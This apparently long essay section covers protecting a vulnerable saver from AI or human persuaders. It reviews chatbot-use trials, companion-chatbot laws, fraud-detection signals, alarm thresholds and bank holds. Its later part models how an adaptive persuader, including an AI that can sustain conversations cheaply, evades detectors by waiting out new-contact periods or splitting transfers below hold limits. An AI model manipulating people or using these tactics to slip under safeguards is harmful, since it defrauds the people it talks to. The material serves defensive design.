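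A new contact has no baseline. The guardian could compare how quickly the new relationship grows with how quickly the saver's earlier friendships grew, or apply the detector to the saver's total contact with everyone.

### Evidence that exposure matters

Contact is a useful signal only if it is related to influence, and there is evidence that it is. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude from the latest research that AI-generated content tends to be more persuasive when people have spent longer with the system and their exchanges have been more personal. They describe the evidence on tailoring messages to the individual (personalisation) as mixed. Some studies found that it added about three percentage points to persuasion, and others found little or no effect.

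The link between longer interaction and persuasion could run in either direction. Talking for longer may make people easier to persuade, but people who find a chatbot convincing also have a reason to keep talking.

The most detailed evidence on time spent with a chatbot comes from a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. These combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which includes distress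 at being separated from the chatbot.

After accounting for their starting scores, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and had more problematic use. Time was more strongly linked to dependence than to problematic use, with regression coefficients of 0.10 and 0.04 on scales of the same length.

But the researchers randomised only the voice and the topic. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so a breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to the chatbot more. The team's two preregistered research questions were also about voice and topic, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising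 both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

One randomised comparison suggests that time spent with a chatbot does not fully explain dependence on it. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those who used text. But among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed. This advantage of the voice versions faded with heavy use.

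All these amounts are small. The average participant used the chatbot for 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a night.

Other studies of heavy use have had different results. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users did have smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they already had few people to talk to. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier AI use, and studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence.

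If dependent people talk for longer, a trigger based on long sessions can help a guardian find them, even if the extra time causes none of the harm. But a time limit protects people only if the extra time causes some of it. To test this, researchers could cap daily use for a random half of a group of willing heavy users and compare the two halves' dependence a few months later.

Persuasion also doesn't always require long sessions. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants had to chat with the AI for only 15 minutes a day, and it still persuaded nearly half of them to install an app. A rule based on session length could easily have missed this, but one based on rising contact frequency might have done better, since each participant went from no contact to daily contact within a week.

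### Break reminders and companion-chatbot laws

OpenAI added break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and several governments now require something similar from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

California's first law on AI companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, as Nalaschi (2026) explains in *Analyzing the New AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default display a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

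New York requires a notice at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that. The requirement covers users of all ages, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, but operators only have to tell them that they are not communicating with a human. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins. An operator could perhaps restart the clock after every short pause, and someone who talks for two hours and 50 minutes every evening would never get the three-hour notice.

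MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states with reminder rules by mid-2026. Five, including New York, require three-hour reminders for everyone, and four, including California, require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

China's rules took effect on July 15, 2026, and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The service must remind the user to watch the time for every two hours of continuous use. Law firms differ on which users this duty covers. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the steps a provider must take when a user shows signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), puts it in a separate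 sentence that applies to every user. If the translation is right, the reminder is content-independent because the provider only has to track time, whereas Latham & Watkins' reading would require someone to judge first whether the user is dependent.

The Chinese rules also require providers to collect details such as a guardian or emergency contact from users, and to alert that person if they discover that the user is facing or has suffered a major loss of property. This could help the saver if the companion service were honest and noticed the danger, but not if the service itself were the persuader.

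California has since moved from reminders to limits. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can use chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in late June. That version set a default limit of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. It also banned push notifications during certain hours and prohibited chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks. Operators would have had until July 1, 2027 to comply.

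This design is much stronger than a reminder. A short pause doesn't reset the daily total, and a child charmed by the chatbot can't remove the limit alone. The design would be harder to justify for adults, who have no parent to set the exception.

From January 1, 2027, New York's newest law will prohibit a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with a minor, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. These include certain suggestions a chatbot might make to a child, so enforcing the law will involve examining what chatbots say, not only how long they talk.

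No published trial seems to have tested whether any of these reminders leads people to stop, or to trust the chatbot less. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation, so reminders that merely repeat that the chatbot is a machine may not work either. The browser-extension warnings that Elangovan and colleagues tested raised users' awareness without significantly changing what they did. A break might work better than a label because it interrupts the conversation, but users can quickly dismiss a reminder to take one.

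Comparing states could provide better evidence. If operators released session lengths, researchers could check whether minors in Connecticut and Washington stop sooner than minors in Idaho or Nebraska, where the reminder comes every three hours. Shorter sessions still wouldn't prove that users were less dependent or harder to persuade.

If the persuader posed as a person on an ordinary messaging app, none of these laws would help the saver, and the saver's own phone would have to do the counting.

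### When the fraud depends on a long call

Duration is a much stronger signal in "digital arrest", a fraud now widespread in India. A caller posing as a police officer or another official tells the victim that a parcel in their name contained drugs, or that criminals have used their bank account. On a video call, a supposed investigator, sometimes in a fake police station or courtroom, then tells the victim that they are under arrest and must stay on camera. The call can last for hours or, with interruptions, for days. The fraudsters forbid the victim to tell anyone and eventually demand a money transfer so that the authorities can "verify" the funds. In October 2024, Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned in a radio address that Indian law has no such procedure.

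The long call is part of how this fraud works, because victims who stay on camera can't easily ask a relative or call the real police. The fraudsters can suppress the long-session signal only by giving up some of this control. They could hang up and call back every hour, but each gap would give the victim a chance to check the story.

Honest calls seldom involve hours of contact with an unknown number. People spend hours on video with partners, relatives and colleagues, but those contacts are usually in their address book or connect through a work account. A trigger might fire when a call with an unsaved number lasts more than an hour, or when calls with that number total more than three hours in a day. It would occasionally fire on a legitimate long session with technical support or a new client.

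The fraudster posing as an officer may be watching, and could explain away a warning on the victim's screen or order the victim to dismiss it. The phone could instead send a silent alert to a relative the victim has chosen in advance, who could call on another line or visit.

A 24-hour payment hold could run out while the victim is still on camera and still frightened. If the phone or telephone company could tell the bank about the call, the bank could start counting the 24 hours only once the call had ended, giving the victim a full day away from the fraudster.

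A long romance or investment fraud is different because the persuader can make its case in short daily conversations, without controlling every hour of the saver's day. It may prefer short conversations because constant contact could make the saver's family suspicious.

### New friendships, illness and work

If a contact sent a steady average of three messages a day, with only random variation, the CUSUM detector above would almost never raise a false alarm. Most of its false alarms would instead come from real but innocent changes in the user's life.

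A new friendship or romance is the hardest case because all four measures rise, as they would with a skilled persuader. Two people who like each other go from no messages to dozens a day, talk past midnight and neglect their other friends for a while. If the saver has just met someone kind, blocking the chat or calling the family could be humiliating and might damage the relationship.

Illness can produce similar patterns of contact. Someone confined to bed may talk to a chatbot for much of the day, and a parent with a child in hospital may call the ward at three in the morning. Even a false alarm in these cases can come when the user is unusually vulnerable, so a friendly question from a relative may still be welcome.

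Work produces the longest sessions. A programmer may spend eight hours a day with an AI assistant, and a deadline can double anyone's messages to a colleague. China's rules exclude work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and a guardian could similarly ignore work accounts. But this exemption may not be safe, because in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the link between daily time and emotional dependence was stronger for people assigned non-personal topics than for those who could talk about anything.

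Heavy use isn't necessarily harmful either. Fang and colleagues cite research finding that intensely involved players of online games had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely people who played casually. Strong attachment to a chatbot also seems rare. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. If a trigger flagged the heaviest 5% of users, at least 97% of those flagged would show no such signs, even if the trigger caught everyone who did.

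Because a rise in contact causes so many false alarms, it justifies only mild measures. The guardian could show the saver a monthly chart of who has taken up their time and which friends they have stopped writing to. It could also ask whether anyone else has met the new contact. Neither step accuses the contact of anything, and neither would harm an honest new friend.

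## Combining signals and setting thresholds

False alarms are a serious problem when a trigger holds people's payments, though they hardly matter when it starts something as mild as a monthly chart. Because fraud is rare, the number of false alarms depends heavily on how a bank combines its signals and sets its thresholds.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a bank's customers make 1,000,000 payments to new payees, and 500 of these are fraudulent. The bank holds any payment that is unusually large for the customer. This amount rule catches 90% of the frauds and flags 5% of the honest payments.

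The bank therefore holds 450 fraudulent payments. It also holds 5% of the 999,500 honest payments, or 49,975, so fewer than 1% of the payments it holds are fraudulent. Even if the bank halved its false alarms without missing another fraud, that share would stay below 2%.

Now suppose the bank also requires a second signal, such as a new contact on the customer's phone in the past three months. This signal appears in 80% of frauds and 4% of honest cases, and it is independent of the amount. The bank now catches 360 of the 450 frauds, or 72% of the total. It also holds 4% of the 49,975 honest payments, or about 1,999. About 15% of its holds are now on frauds, and it delays 96% fewer honest customers.

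This improvement depends on the two signals being independent among honest payments, which they often aren't. Someone buying a house makes unusually large payments and deals with a new solicitor, surveyor and removal company. If 30% of honest large payments followed a new contact, instead of 4%, the combined rule would raise about 15,000 false alarms, and only 2.3% of the payments it held would be fraudulent. A bank should therefore measure how often signals occur together in honest payments before it relies on a combination.

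### "All" and "any" rules

A rule that requires all of its signals is easy to evade, because the persuader only has to suppress one and can choose the easiest. If the saver's persuader waits until it no longer counts as a new contact, the combined rule never fires, however large the payment. Android's in-call banking warning has the same weakness, since it requires an unknown caller, a shared screen and an open banking app.

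A rule that fires on any of its signals is much harder to evade, because the persuader has to suppress all of them, but it also raises many more false alarms. If the bank held every payment that was either unusually large or preceded by a new contact, it would catch 490 of the 500 frauds and delay 87,956 honest payments. Compared with the amount rule alone, this would add about 950 false alarms for each extra fraud caught.

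The bank could compromise by requiring some but not all of the signals. Suppose it adds a third independent signal, a phone call in progress during the payment, which is also present in 80% of frauds and 4% of honest cases. It then holds any payment with at least two of the three signals.

| Rule | Frauds caught (of 500) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large amount | 450 | 49,975 | 0.9% |
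| Large amount and new contact | 360 | 1,999 | 15% |
| Large amount or new contact | 490 | 87,956 | 0.6% |
| Any two of large amount, new contact and call | 464 | 5,437 | 8% |

The two-of-three rule catches slightly more frauds than the amount rule, with about a ninth of the false alarms. It also becomes less effective more gradually as persuaders adapt. If every persuader waited long enough to stop being a new contact, the rule would still catch 72% of frauds, because most would involve both a large amount and a call. But a persuader who also avoided phone calls would never trigger it.

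### Ranking events under a fixed budget

Someone has to choose thresholds for all of these rules, such as how large a payment must be to trigger an alarm. An alternative is to decide how many alarms people can handle and reserve them for the most suspicious events.

In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) used this approach on about 370 million emails sent to or from employees of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States between March 2013 and January 2017. They looked for emails that trick a chosen employee into entering a password on a fake login page. The laboratory's records contained only seven successful attacks, while a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have meant about 370,000 false alarms.

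New senders were far too common to be a useful signal on their own. A rule that fired on every unfamiliar sender name would have raised more than 1.1 million alerts, even excluding senders who later became regular correspondents. When the laboratory's security staff checked a sample of such emails, they found conference invitations, mailing-list notices and messages from help desks.

The researchers' method, Directed Anomaly Scoring, does not depend on content. For privacy reasons, the researchers had no access to the text of the emails or the pages they linked to. The system considers an email only once someone clicks a link in it, and it describes each click with four numbers.

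Two of the numbers describe the link's domain. They are the number of times employees had visited it before and the number of days between the first visit and the email's arrival. The other two describe the sender and depend on the kind of impersonation. If the sender uses a trusted person's name, the system counts the days on which that name and address had appeared together and the weeks with email from that name every weekday, because a familiar name with an unfamiliar address is suspicious. For an unknown sender, it counts the days on which the name had been used and, separately, the days on which the address had been used. If an employee's account sent the email after a login from a new internet address, the system counts the employee's previous logins from that address's city and the number of colleagues who had logged in from there.

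The system then compares each click with every other click. A click earns one point each time it is at least as suspicious as the other click on all four numbers. The system sorts the clicks by score and passes the top ones to the security team, up to the team's budget.

A simplified example with two numbers shows how this works. Lower numbers are more suspicious here.

| Click | Earlier visits to the domain | Days the sender had been active | Score |
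|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| C | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 900 | 300 | 0 |

Click A beats B and D on both numbers, so it earns two points. Click C comes from a completely new sender, but it leads to a site that employees often visit, so it beats only D. If the team could investigate only one alert, it would choose A, without having to decide how many visits make a domain safe.

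Ranking a whole month of clicks at once could leave an attack undetected for weeks, so the system also works in real time. Each night it ranks the past month's clicks and saves the most suspicious, keeping 30 for each alert in the daily budget. It raises an alert as soon as a new click is at least as suspicious as one of the saved clicks. The budget is therefore a target that the system can exceed. With a budget of ten alerts a day, the system raised ten or fewer on 80% of the 100 days the researchers sampled, and none on nearly 20%.

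### How well the ranking worked

The system detected 17 of 19 attack campaigns, including six of the seven successful attacks in the laboratory's records and two successful ones that the laboratory hadn't known about. Three standard methods for finding unusual events caught only three or four of the 19 with the same data and budget. The best of them would have needed 91 alerts a day to detect 17. Their wasted alerts were for clicks that were unusual in a harmless way, such as a link to an exceptionally popular site, or unusual on only one measure.

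Catching 17 out of 19 attacks probably overstates the share the system would catch. Some of the 19 were already on record, and the researchers found the rest by checking alerts from an earlier version of the detector and from a version that ranked all the clicks together. An attack that the laboratory never noticed and that neither version ranked highly would not be among the 19.

Ho and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.004%, but this is a share of all emails, and nobody clicked a link in the great majority of them. The laboratory had only about 1,400 emails a day with a clicked link, and ten alerts a day are about 0.7% of those. That rate is still low, but it is fairer to compare with the bank's 5%.

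At ten alerts a day, the system would have produced about 12,000 alerts over the 1,232-day test period for 17 detected campaigns, so hardly any of the alerts were right. The share that were right was lower than for the bank's amount rule, but the system was practical because the false alarms went to trained analysts rather than employees. The analysts dismissed more than 98% of the alerts in about two seconds each by looking at the subject, sender and link. They spent about 30 seconds on each of the others, so a month's alerts took one person less than 15 minutes.

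The saver has no such analyst. If the guardian sends its alarms to the saver, each one interrupts someone who may already trust the persuader. The researchers estimated that if their system showed warning pages to employees instead, the median employee would see two in almost four years. This suggests ranking could keep interruptions rare, but they didn't test whether people would heed the warnings.

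Ranking also works better for a bank than for a single phone. The laboratory could compare each click with those of thousands of colleagues, whereas the saver might pay only a few new payees a month. The system performed as well with three months of records as with six, but with only one month it missed one more attack and its median rose from seven to 18 alerts a day. A newly installed guardian would also have too little history.

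A fixed budget also has disadvantages. In a month without fraud, the system still flags the most suspicious innocent events, and in a month with many attacks, some can push others out of the budget. Because a click has to look suspicious on every measure to score highly, the ranking behaves somewhat like an "all" rule. One of the two missed attacks used a page hosted on Dropbox, whose good reputation made the link look safe. The researchers suggest ranking one click above another if it is more suspicious on a minimum number of measures, much like the bank's two-of-three rule.

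No independent team appears to have published a replication of the method on another organisation's email, so it is unclear how much the results depend on one laboratory's unusually complete records and experienced staff.

### What interruptions do to the people who see them

False alarms take up people's time and can also lead to habituation, in which people who see many warnings stop reading them and miss the one that matters. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a literature review for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, warns of "cognitive fatigue and muscle memory effects" and recommends showing warnings only on riskier payments. But it draws this concern largely from other settings and says only that the same effects could occur in payments.

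*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. In its online experiment, 8,958 British adults each completed three payment tasks in a simulated banking app: paying for a kitchen renovation, buying a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and settling an overdue tax bill. One task per participant was a scam, with clues that a careful reader could spot. Participants earned money for making honest payments and lost money for paying a scammer or cancelling an honest payment.

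The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of the app. The control version had warnings like those banks already used. Other versions added messages about how much the user could lose, or prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Half of the versions also asked questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when the answers suggested a high risk.

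| Version of the app | Paid the scammer | Honest payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 22% | 57% |
| Loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Loss messages and buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based warnings and loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Risk-based warnings and buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based warnings, loss messages and buttons | 6% | 49% |

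Showing fewer warnings did not significantly change how many people paid the scammer, but it helped people complete honest payments. The buttons affected fraud much more. This result is encouraging for structural measures, because a button that postpones a payment lets the user start a hold without working out what is wrong with the request.

The experiment also found signs of habituation. The loss messages reduced fraud when the scam came first but had no significant effect when it came third. The risk-based version with buttons kept working, cutting the share who paid the scammer from 27% to 5% when the scam came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third. But three tasks in one sitting can't show how people would respond after a year of warnings. The control group also fell for fewer scams by the third task, so there was less fraud for the messages to prevent.

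In some of the risk-based versions, the researchers deliberately had the app misclassify some honest payments as risky. These false alarms reduced completed honest payments by about three percentage points. They had no significant effect on fraud, so there was no sign that a few false alarms made people ignore the real warning.

Akesson and colleagues argue that the best version does more good than harm, because it reduced fraudulent payments by 81% and honest ones by only 12%. But these percentages aren't directly comparable when fraud is rare. The experiment had two honest payments for every fraudulent one, whereas the bank in the example has 1,999. If the same percentage-point changes applied to the bank's million payments, this version would prevent 90 frauds and stop about 70,000 honest payments, or nearly 780 for each fraud prevented.

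Far fewer honest payments would probably be lost in real use. The researchers think they exaggerated the loss by telling participants that some payments might not be legitimate. Real customers usually know their own plumber, and a payment they save for later isn't lost. But the benefit could also be smaller in real use, since nobody in the study had spent months gaining the participants' trust.

### Friction after the British reimbursement rule

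Since October 7, 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making domestic transfers themselves, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule gave firms a strong reason to interrupt more payments, and could have shown how much those interruptions inconvenienced honest customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, covers the rule's first year and the publication of data on each large bank's fraud record. It does not evaluate the separate power to delay suspicious payments.

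The evaluation found that the value of these scams on Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so the researchers had no comparison group and could not measure how much of the fall it caused. They consider the rule a key driver, partly because fraud fell most at the firms that had the highest fraud rates. Some of that pattern could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high rates to fall on their own.

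Friction clearly rose, with firms describing more warnings, questions, delays and frozen payments in interviews and surveys. Eight of the 23 firms that supplied information on their controls reported introducing holds or pauses for high-risk transfers. But the firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on how many payments they held, how many of those were legitimate or how long the delays lasted. The false alarm rate is therefore still unknown after a year of tighter controls across a whole country.

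The few available figures are mixed. The volume of instant payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year, and the body that handles complaints against financial firms reported relatively few about delays. But one company reported that, at one stage, the completion rate fell by about ten percentage points for payments through Open Banking, which lets customers pay merchants straight from their bank accounts. The drop came after a payment firm began requiring a card reader the first time a customer paid a merchant. This is a fairly mild measure triggered by a new payee, and most of the abandoned payments were probably honest. However, the company had an interest in reducing friction, and its figure may not be typical.

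The evaluation estimates that the policies cost firms £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million before counting any fraud that moved elsewhere. The net benefit also excludes the cost of friction to customers, which the researchers could not quantify. If each delay cost an honest customer £5, between 3.4 million and 5.8 million delays a year would cancel the benefit.

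Some firms also told the researchers that they were moving from simple value thresholds to warnings that consider the type of scam and the customer's risk. This should reduce false alarms, but it gives more weight to information that a persuader can influence, such as the customer's reason for paying.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

A guardian can set different thresholds for different responses. Weak signals trigger only the least burdensome measures, and the guardian saves more burdensome ones for strong signals or large possible losses.

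Simple arithmetic can show where to set each threshold. In the bank's example, the odds that a payment is fraudulent start at 500 to 999,500, or 1 to 1,999. Each independent signal multiplies these odds by the share of frauds that have the signal, divided by the share of honest payments that have it. A large amount multiplies them by 90/5, or 18, bringing them to about 1 to 111. A new contact then multiplies them by 80/4, or 20, bringing them to about 1 to 6.

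A measure is worth using when

odds of fraud > c / (s × L)

Here c is the average cost of a false alarm, s is the share of frauds the measure stops, and L is the amount at risk. Suppose a hold costs an honest customer 5 in inconvenience and stops one fraud in five, and the average fraud takes 2,000. The hold is worthwhile if the odds of fraud are better than 5 to 400, or 1 to 80. A large amount alone doesn't meet that threshold, but a large amount combined with a new contact does. A brief notice that costs 0.10 and stops one fraud in 50 needs odds of only 1 to 400, so a large amount alone is enough to justify showing it.

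The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the saver is about to send 100,000 to a new payee, the same hold would save 20,000 on average for each fraudulent payment. That would justify the hold without any other signal if it cost honest customers less than about 10 on average and fraud was as common among payments of this size as among other payments. Delaying a house purchase could cost much more, which is a reason to let customers arrange large payments in advance. Singapore's banks took a related approach by setting a minimum balance for their hold, partly to limit false alarms.

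The weak point in this calculation is s, because there are no public figures on how many deceived customers cancel a payment during a hold. If the hold stopped one fraud in 50 instead of one in five, the bank would need odds of fraud ten times as high to justify the hold.

It is safer to use weak signals to strengthen a hold than to decide whether to start one. The bank could hold every transfer above a certain share of the saver's wealth for 24 hours, then extend the hold to 72 hours if the phone reported a recent new contact or a sharp rise in messages. The phone would only need to send the bank a yes or no, not the conversation. A persuader that suppressed both signals would still face the 24-hour hold, which it could have avoided under an "all" rule that starts a hold only when every signal is present.

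Even measures that are easy to apply can use up the saver's attention. The loss messages in the payment experiment took almost no effort to display, and they were the measure that stopped working by the third task. The weakest signals should therefore trigger measures that the saver doesn't see, such as recording the date of first contact or keeping a copy of the messages for a relative to review later. The guardian could limit visible notices to perhaps one a month and keep them for the most suspicious events. Holds on large payments should not count towards that limit, or a few suspicious but harmless events early in the month could leave the 100,000 unprotected.

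## What a stronger persuader can do below the thresholds

The bank's million-payment example assumed that 90% of frauds involve an unusually large payment and 80% follow a new contact. Those figures describe fraudsters who aren't trying to avoid the rules. A persuader that knows every rule and threshold can adjust its behaviour until its payments look like honest ones. Real fraudsters may adapt less fully, but a guardian weaker than its opponent should plan for full adaptation.

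### When suppressing a signal pays

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model it in *Strategic Classification* as a game between two players. The "Jury" publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their observable features. The "Contestant" sees the rule and can change those features before the Jury applies it, but does so only if acceptance is worth more than the effort or money the change takes. The Jury wants the rule that makes the fewest mistakes once the Contestant has responded.

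For the saver's persuader, acceptance means a payment goes through without a hold. Suppose the guardian treats contacts as new for 30 days, and avoiding a hold is worth 600 to a fraud gang. If each day of waiting costs the gang 10, it will wait, because 30 days cost only 300. If the guardian extends the period to 60 days, waiting costs 600 and the gang no longer profits from it. But an AI persuader that can keep a conversation going for a cent a day would outlast any period people would tolerate.

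The longer period also burdens honest people, since every real friend the saver makes counts as new for twice as long. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that making a rule more robust to gaming also widens the gap in burden between disadvantaged and advantaged groups. Holds could have a similar effect, because a delay matters more to someone with one account and an urgent bill than to someone with savings elsewhere.

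Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They estimated how much it would hurt a spammer to change each of 15 features. Changing the number of words scored 0.1, because spam works at any length. Removing a web address or phone number scored 1, because spam without contact details brings in less money. The resulting classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed the rule only slightly. The researchers chose these scores by judgment and simulated the gaming, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would respond. It does support basing triggers on signals that persuaders would hurt themselves by suppressing.

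Finding the best possible rule is often impractical. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cost functions with a simple structure, but prove that for general cost functions even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a locally optimal rule, roughly one that no small change would improve, is also computationally hard. A guardian on a phone therefore shouldn't try to find the ideal combination of dozens of signals. A simple rule is more useful if someone can calculate the most harm it allows.

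### Avoidable signals for each goal

Whether a persuader can avoid a signal depends on what it wants.

| Goal | New contact | Request | Large or irreversible action | Rising contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the saver's money | Avoidable by waiting or borrowing an identity | Avoidable if the saver raises the subject | Total outflow unavoidable, size of each payment avoidable | Mostly avoidable by increasing contact slowly |
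| Get a password or one-time code | Avoidable | Wording avoidable, disclosure unavoidable | No payment needed | Avoidable |
| Control the saver's phone | Avoidable | Avoidable | Installation or permission unavoidable | Avoidable |
| Divert a company's payments to a supplier | Avoidable by hacking the supplier's email | Change of account number unavoidable | Payment looks routine | No increase needed |

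Some avoidable signals are still expensive to suppress, such as the long calls in a "digital arrest" fraud.

Each goal in the table requires at least one event, usually one that a bank, a phone or a company's payment software can record. A guardian can't rely on a single trigger, because a cap on payments, for example, doesn't protect a password. A persuader that only wants to change the saver's beliefs may need none of these actions.

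A persuader that wants money can still choose the size and timing of each payment it requests, so a useful measure of the protection is how much the persuader can take before a trigger fires.

### Measuring undetected harm

People usually judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches. This measure fails against an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays below it, because the detector then catches 0% of attacks whether the loss it allows is trivial or disastrous.

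*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in a room-sized water treatment plant. The plant adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7. In one attack, the researchers faked a high pH reading so that the pump kept adding acid. Their detector compared each reading with a prediction from a model of the plant and raised an alarm when the two differed too much. It caught this attack and several random ones, so the researchers could have reported a detection rate of 100%.

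The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the statistical test and the threshold. This attacker falsifies the readings as much as possible without setting off the alarm, and so falsifies them less if the engineers lower the threshold.

Urbina and colleagues therefore replaced the detection rate with the greatest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, such as how far the pH can fall in a minute. They plot this against the average time between false alarms, and each threshold gives one point on a curve. A looser threshold generally causes fewer false alarms but lets an undetected attacker cause a larger deviation, so the curve tends to rise. One detector is better than another if its curve is lower, because it allows less harm for the same number of false alarms.

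They use the time between false alarms because the rate alone doesn't show how often false alarms occur. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes a decision every second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes, while one that makes a decision once a day raises one about every three years.

This measure suits a weaker defender because the defender doesn't have to predict the attacker's tactics. The calculation already assumes the most damaging attack that stays below the threshold, so a more intelligent attacker can't make the result worse. A guardian could use it without understanding the persuader's arguments. But the limit covers only the kind of harm someone has chosen to measure and the channels the detector monitors.

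The experiments also showed that detectors with memory perform better. In one, the attacker made a tank's water level appear to rise more slowly than it did, so that the tank would overflow. A test that considered each reading separately allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, prevented spills with one false alarm every 170 minutes. The attacker could falsify every reading by the full threshold under the memoryless test, but under CUSUM it could do so only until the running total reached the threshold, and after that could add only a small allowance each time. Memory also helped on data from a large working water facility in the United States.

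Attackers who acted slowly could still evade some detectors. Against the best of the three models of the plant, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5, which would damage the plant's filters. Against the other two, it took less than three minutes. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely, so the extra time helps only if someone intervenes during it. An attacker who controls every sensor and pump can also send the detector exactly the readings its model predicts.

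The saver's bank has an advantage over the plant because it keeps the balance itself, so the persuader can't falsify it. The persuader also has to act through the saver, who might round up an instalment or send one too early. Urbina and colleagues found that attackers who manipulate pumps instead of sensors face a similar difficulty, because they can't fully predict the effect. But people's spending is much less regular than the water level in a tank, so the bank has to leave more room for honest payments.

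### How much of the 100,000 could leave

Suppose the bank's only rule is a hold, like Singapore's, on transfers that total more than half of the balance within a day. The persuader gets the saver, who has 100,000, to send 50,000 on Monday, 25,000 on Tuesday and 12,500 on Wednesday, each a little over 24 hours after the last. None of these transfers exceeds half of the remaining balance, so the bank holds none of them, and 12,500 is left. After a week, less than 800 would remain.

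Singapore's version could be even weaker, because it doesn't cover accounts with less than S$50,000. If the banks apply that minimum to the current balance, the persuader could take the last 25,000 in one transfer on Wednesday, unless another bank check stopped it.

A stricter daily limit would slow the loss but not stop it. If the bank held any transfer that took the day's total above 10% of the balance, more than half of the money could still leave within a week, and about 96% within 30 days. The rule would also delay many ordinary payments.

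Adding a second rule that covers a longer period works better. Suppose the bank also holds any transfer that would bring withdrawals over the past 30 days above 60% of the balance at the start of that period. The saver can still send 50,000 on Monday and 10,000 on Tuesday, but the bank would hold any further transfer in those 30 days, so at most 60,000 can leave without a hold.

The bank could use its records of honest customers to find out how often each rule would raise a false alarm. The figures in the last column below are invented to show what such a comparison might look like for the saver.

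| The bank holds transfers above | Most that can leave in 30 days without a hold | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the balance in a day | Almost 100,000 | 10 years |
| 60% of the opening balance in 30 days | 60,000 | 8 years |
| 30% of the opening balance in 30 days | 30,000 | 3 years |
| 10% of the opening balance in 30 days | 10,000 | 6 months |

With these figures, replacing the one-day rule with the 60% rule would reduce untriggered loss by 40,000 but cause slightly more false alarms. The bank might keep both rules, since the one-day rule can start a hold sooner.

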